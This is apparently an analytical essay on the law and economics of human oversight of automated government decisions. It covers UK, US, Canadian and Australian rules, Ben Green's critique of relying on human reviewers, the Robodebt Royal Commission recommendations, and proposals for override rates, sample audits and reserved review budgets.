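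The Act changes what an agency has to pay for. Reviewing 10,000 decisions for 20 minutes each would take about 3,333 staff hours. If the agency automated the decisions and 2 per cent of people requested a one-hour review, it would need only 200 hours. The saving is real if the software is accurate and people can easily object. If few people know how to object, the agency saves even more but corrects fewer mistakes.

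Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit payments had little evidence beyond a travel record, so it is debatable whether their involvement would count.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test the AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI.

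A short-staffed agency can cheaply avoid the oversight requirements in two ways. It can argue that the AI only informs a decision and is not its principal basis, or its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to the budget office, so that option at least leaves a record. Rojas, the Department of Agriculture official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" six months after the deadline. The memorandum does not bind states such as Michigan, and a later administration can easily replace it, as this one replaced a year-old memorandum.

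Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. Federal departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments may also have to pay for outside expert reviews, explanations of decisions, and a way to challenge them. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply.

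The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a financial reason to choose answers that give a lower score. It can also lower the score by 15 per cent if it reports enough measures to reduce the risk. A system that scores 55 per cent, just inside the third level, would then fall to the second and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The reduction is reasonable if the measures work, but a department could list measures it lacks the staff to carry out. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can challenge answers that look wrong.

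| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What an agency has to pay for | How it could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; changes under negotiation | Officials who reach their own decisions, or safeguards for automated ones | Have an official approve almost everything |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 for benefits systems | Trained overseers, monitoring and software they can override | Show staff a warning about automation bias |
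| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force since February 2026 for automated decisions | Explanations and staff to handle objections | Offer a review that few people can find |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Deadline passed in April 2026 | Testing, monitoring, training, oversight and appeals | Say the AI only informs the decision |
| Canada's directive | Updated in June 2025 | Impact assessment, expert review and, for high-impact systems, human decisions | Answer the questionnaire to get a lower level |

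### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green objects to human oversight rules even when agencies follow them honestly. He argues that most research shows people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and often make decisions worse when they overrule the algorithm. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, so they may not be worth paying for as an aid to reviewers, though claimants still need them to appeal.

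A rule that relies on human reviewers does harm if they can't provide the protection it promises, because it makes a bad system look safe. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentences, and that if it can change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

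The rules can also move blame from the people who chose a system to those who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but senior officers had decided to rely on the system.

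Green would make the agency justify the system before anyone uses it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows that it helps | Only people |
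| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows that it helps |

Before having people and software work together, the agency would have to show that the combination works. It would test the arrangement first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. After the launch, it would keep monitoring the officials, including whether their overrides differ by race.

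The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it. Green proposes that state and federal agencies follow the procedure for making regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

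### How far Green's argument holds

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Screeners in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores because they could look up the family's history themselves. Green cites that study but gives more weight to research in which people did badly, much of which tested members of the public on artificial tasks. A safer conclusion is that oversight fails under common working conditions, which is still a strong reason to test it before relying on it.

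Green also argues that effective oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. This is a fair point about a system with the wrong aim, since a reviewer who catches every factual error leaves the aim unchanged. But it means Green counts reviewers' successes against them as well as their failures. For a system with a legitimate aim, such as paying a benefit to those entitled to it, better error correction is an improvement.

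Agencies can reduce institutional oversight to paperwork too. The board that approved HMRC's data sharing and the ministers who approved Robodebt each depended on information from people who wanted the plan to go ahead. Green's requirement to publish the evidence would help, because outsiders such as Advice NI could have pointed out what the officials had missed.

Public approval is a weaker safeguard for unpopular groups. Dutch and Australian politicians wanted to be tough on benefit fraud, so an elected body might have approved either country's system even if it had accurate information. Unpopular groups therefore still need courts and appeals.

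Green's proposal has one financial advantage, which is that testing costs roughly the same whether the software will handle 10,000 cases or a million, while the cost of reviewing every case rises with the caseload. However, a good test can't reveal that one claimant's record is out of date. Someone still has to be able to correct that case, and Green does not propose simply removing people from the process.

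### The Robodebt recommendations

The Robodebt Royal Commission addressed the financial pressure more directly. Under recommendation 15.5, departments would document the assumptions and methods behind the savings they expect from checking benefit claims, and under 15.6 they would give those documents to the finance department. This takes little staff time, and it would have given finance officials a chance to question Robodebt's inflated estimates.

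Documentation alone would not have been enough in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority's 2013 plan stated its assumptions openly, but did not count the cost to eligible applicants of waiting for their money. A finance department also wants savings, so it may not object to a harm that falls outside the budget. The recommendations would be stronger if they required departments to estimate the costs to claimants and later publish the scheme's actual savings.

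Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. Publishing the rules for Robodebt would have let any accountant see the problem with using averages. Publication is less useful where the fault lies in the data or in how staff use the results, as with HMRC's travel records.

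Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality, fairness and ease of use. The body could be new or part of an existing organisation. An auditor outside the agency would not lose money by finding mistakes. But the power to audit does not include the power to stop a system, so an agency could accept the findings and do nothing.

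The Australian government accepted, or accepted in principle, all of the commission's recommendations in November 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a general framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The commission had only asked the government to "consider" these reforms, so a consultation partly meets the wording but gives claimants no new protection. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman was still criticising the health department for not following recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 in aged care.

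From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's federal privacy law, including most federal agencies, will have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, significant decisions. This will help people find out that such a program exists, but it won't give them a human reviewer, an error rate or the algorithm.

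### Override rates, sample audits and reserved budgets

Agencies could publish how often officials override their software. A rate close to zero, as in Poland, would be a reason to investigate. But a regulator that treats a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping would encourage officials to override some results just to raise it. Suppose software gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and officials reverse 500 decisions at random. The published override rate would equal the software's error rate of 5 per cent, but officials would correct about 25 mistakes and create about 475 new ones, raising the total from 500 to about 950.

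An override rate is useful only alongside evidence of whether the overrides were right. The Allegheny study shows that researchers can work this out from an agency's records. No known trial has tested whether publishing override rates makes officials more careful.

Sample audits have a better record. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a sample of only 160 survivors' claims to estimate how many automated decisions were wrong. Michigan's much larger review found thousands of unjustified fraud findings. These reviews show that audits can find errors that appeals miss, but they don't show that regular audits make an agency more accurate.

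An audit also needs someone with a duty to act on it. At the veterans' department, the responsible office closed an analyst's report of faulty decision letters without fixing them. A government could require an agency to suspend automated decisions if a sample shows too many errors. This would give managers a reason to fix the software, but also to choose a lenient auditor, so someone outside the agency should select the sample.

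A budget reserved for review would stop managers from spending the money on something else. It could have kept Dutch tax officials working on parents' objections instead of on checks to meet the savings target. US Medicare comes closest to this arrangement. It reimburses the companies that hear appeals for their costs, whatever they decide. That removes the financial reason to reject an appeal, but nobody has compared it with other ways of paying for the same work.

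The reserve would have to grow with the caseload, or reviewers would have less time for each case. Protecting the money could also keep an agency from spending it where it would prevent more mistakes. HMRC's addition of ferry and Channel Tunnel records, for example, can stop false matches before anyone has to review them.
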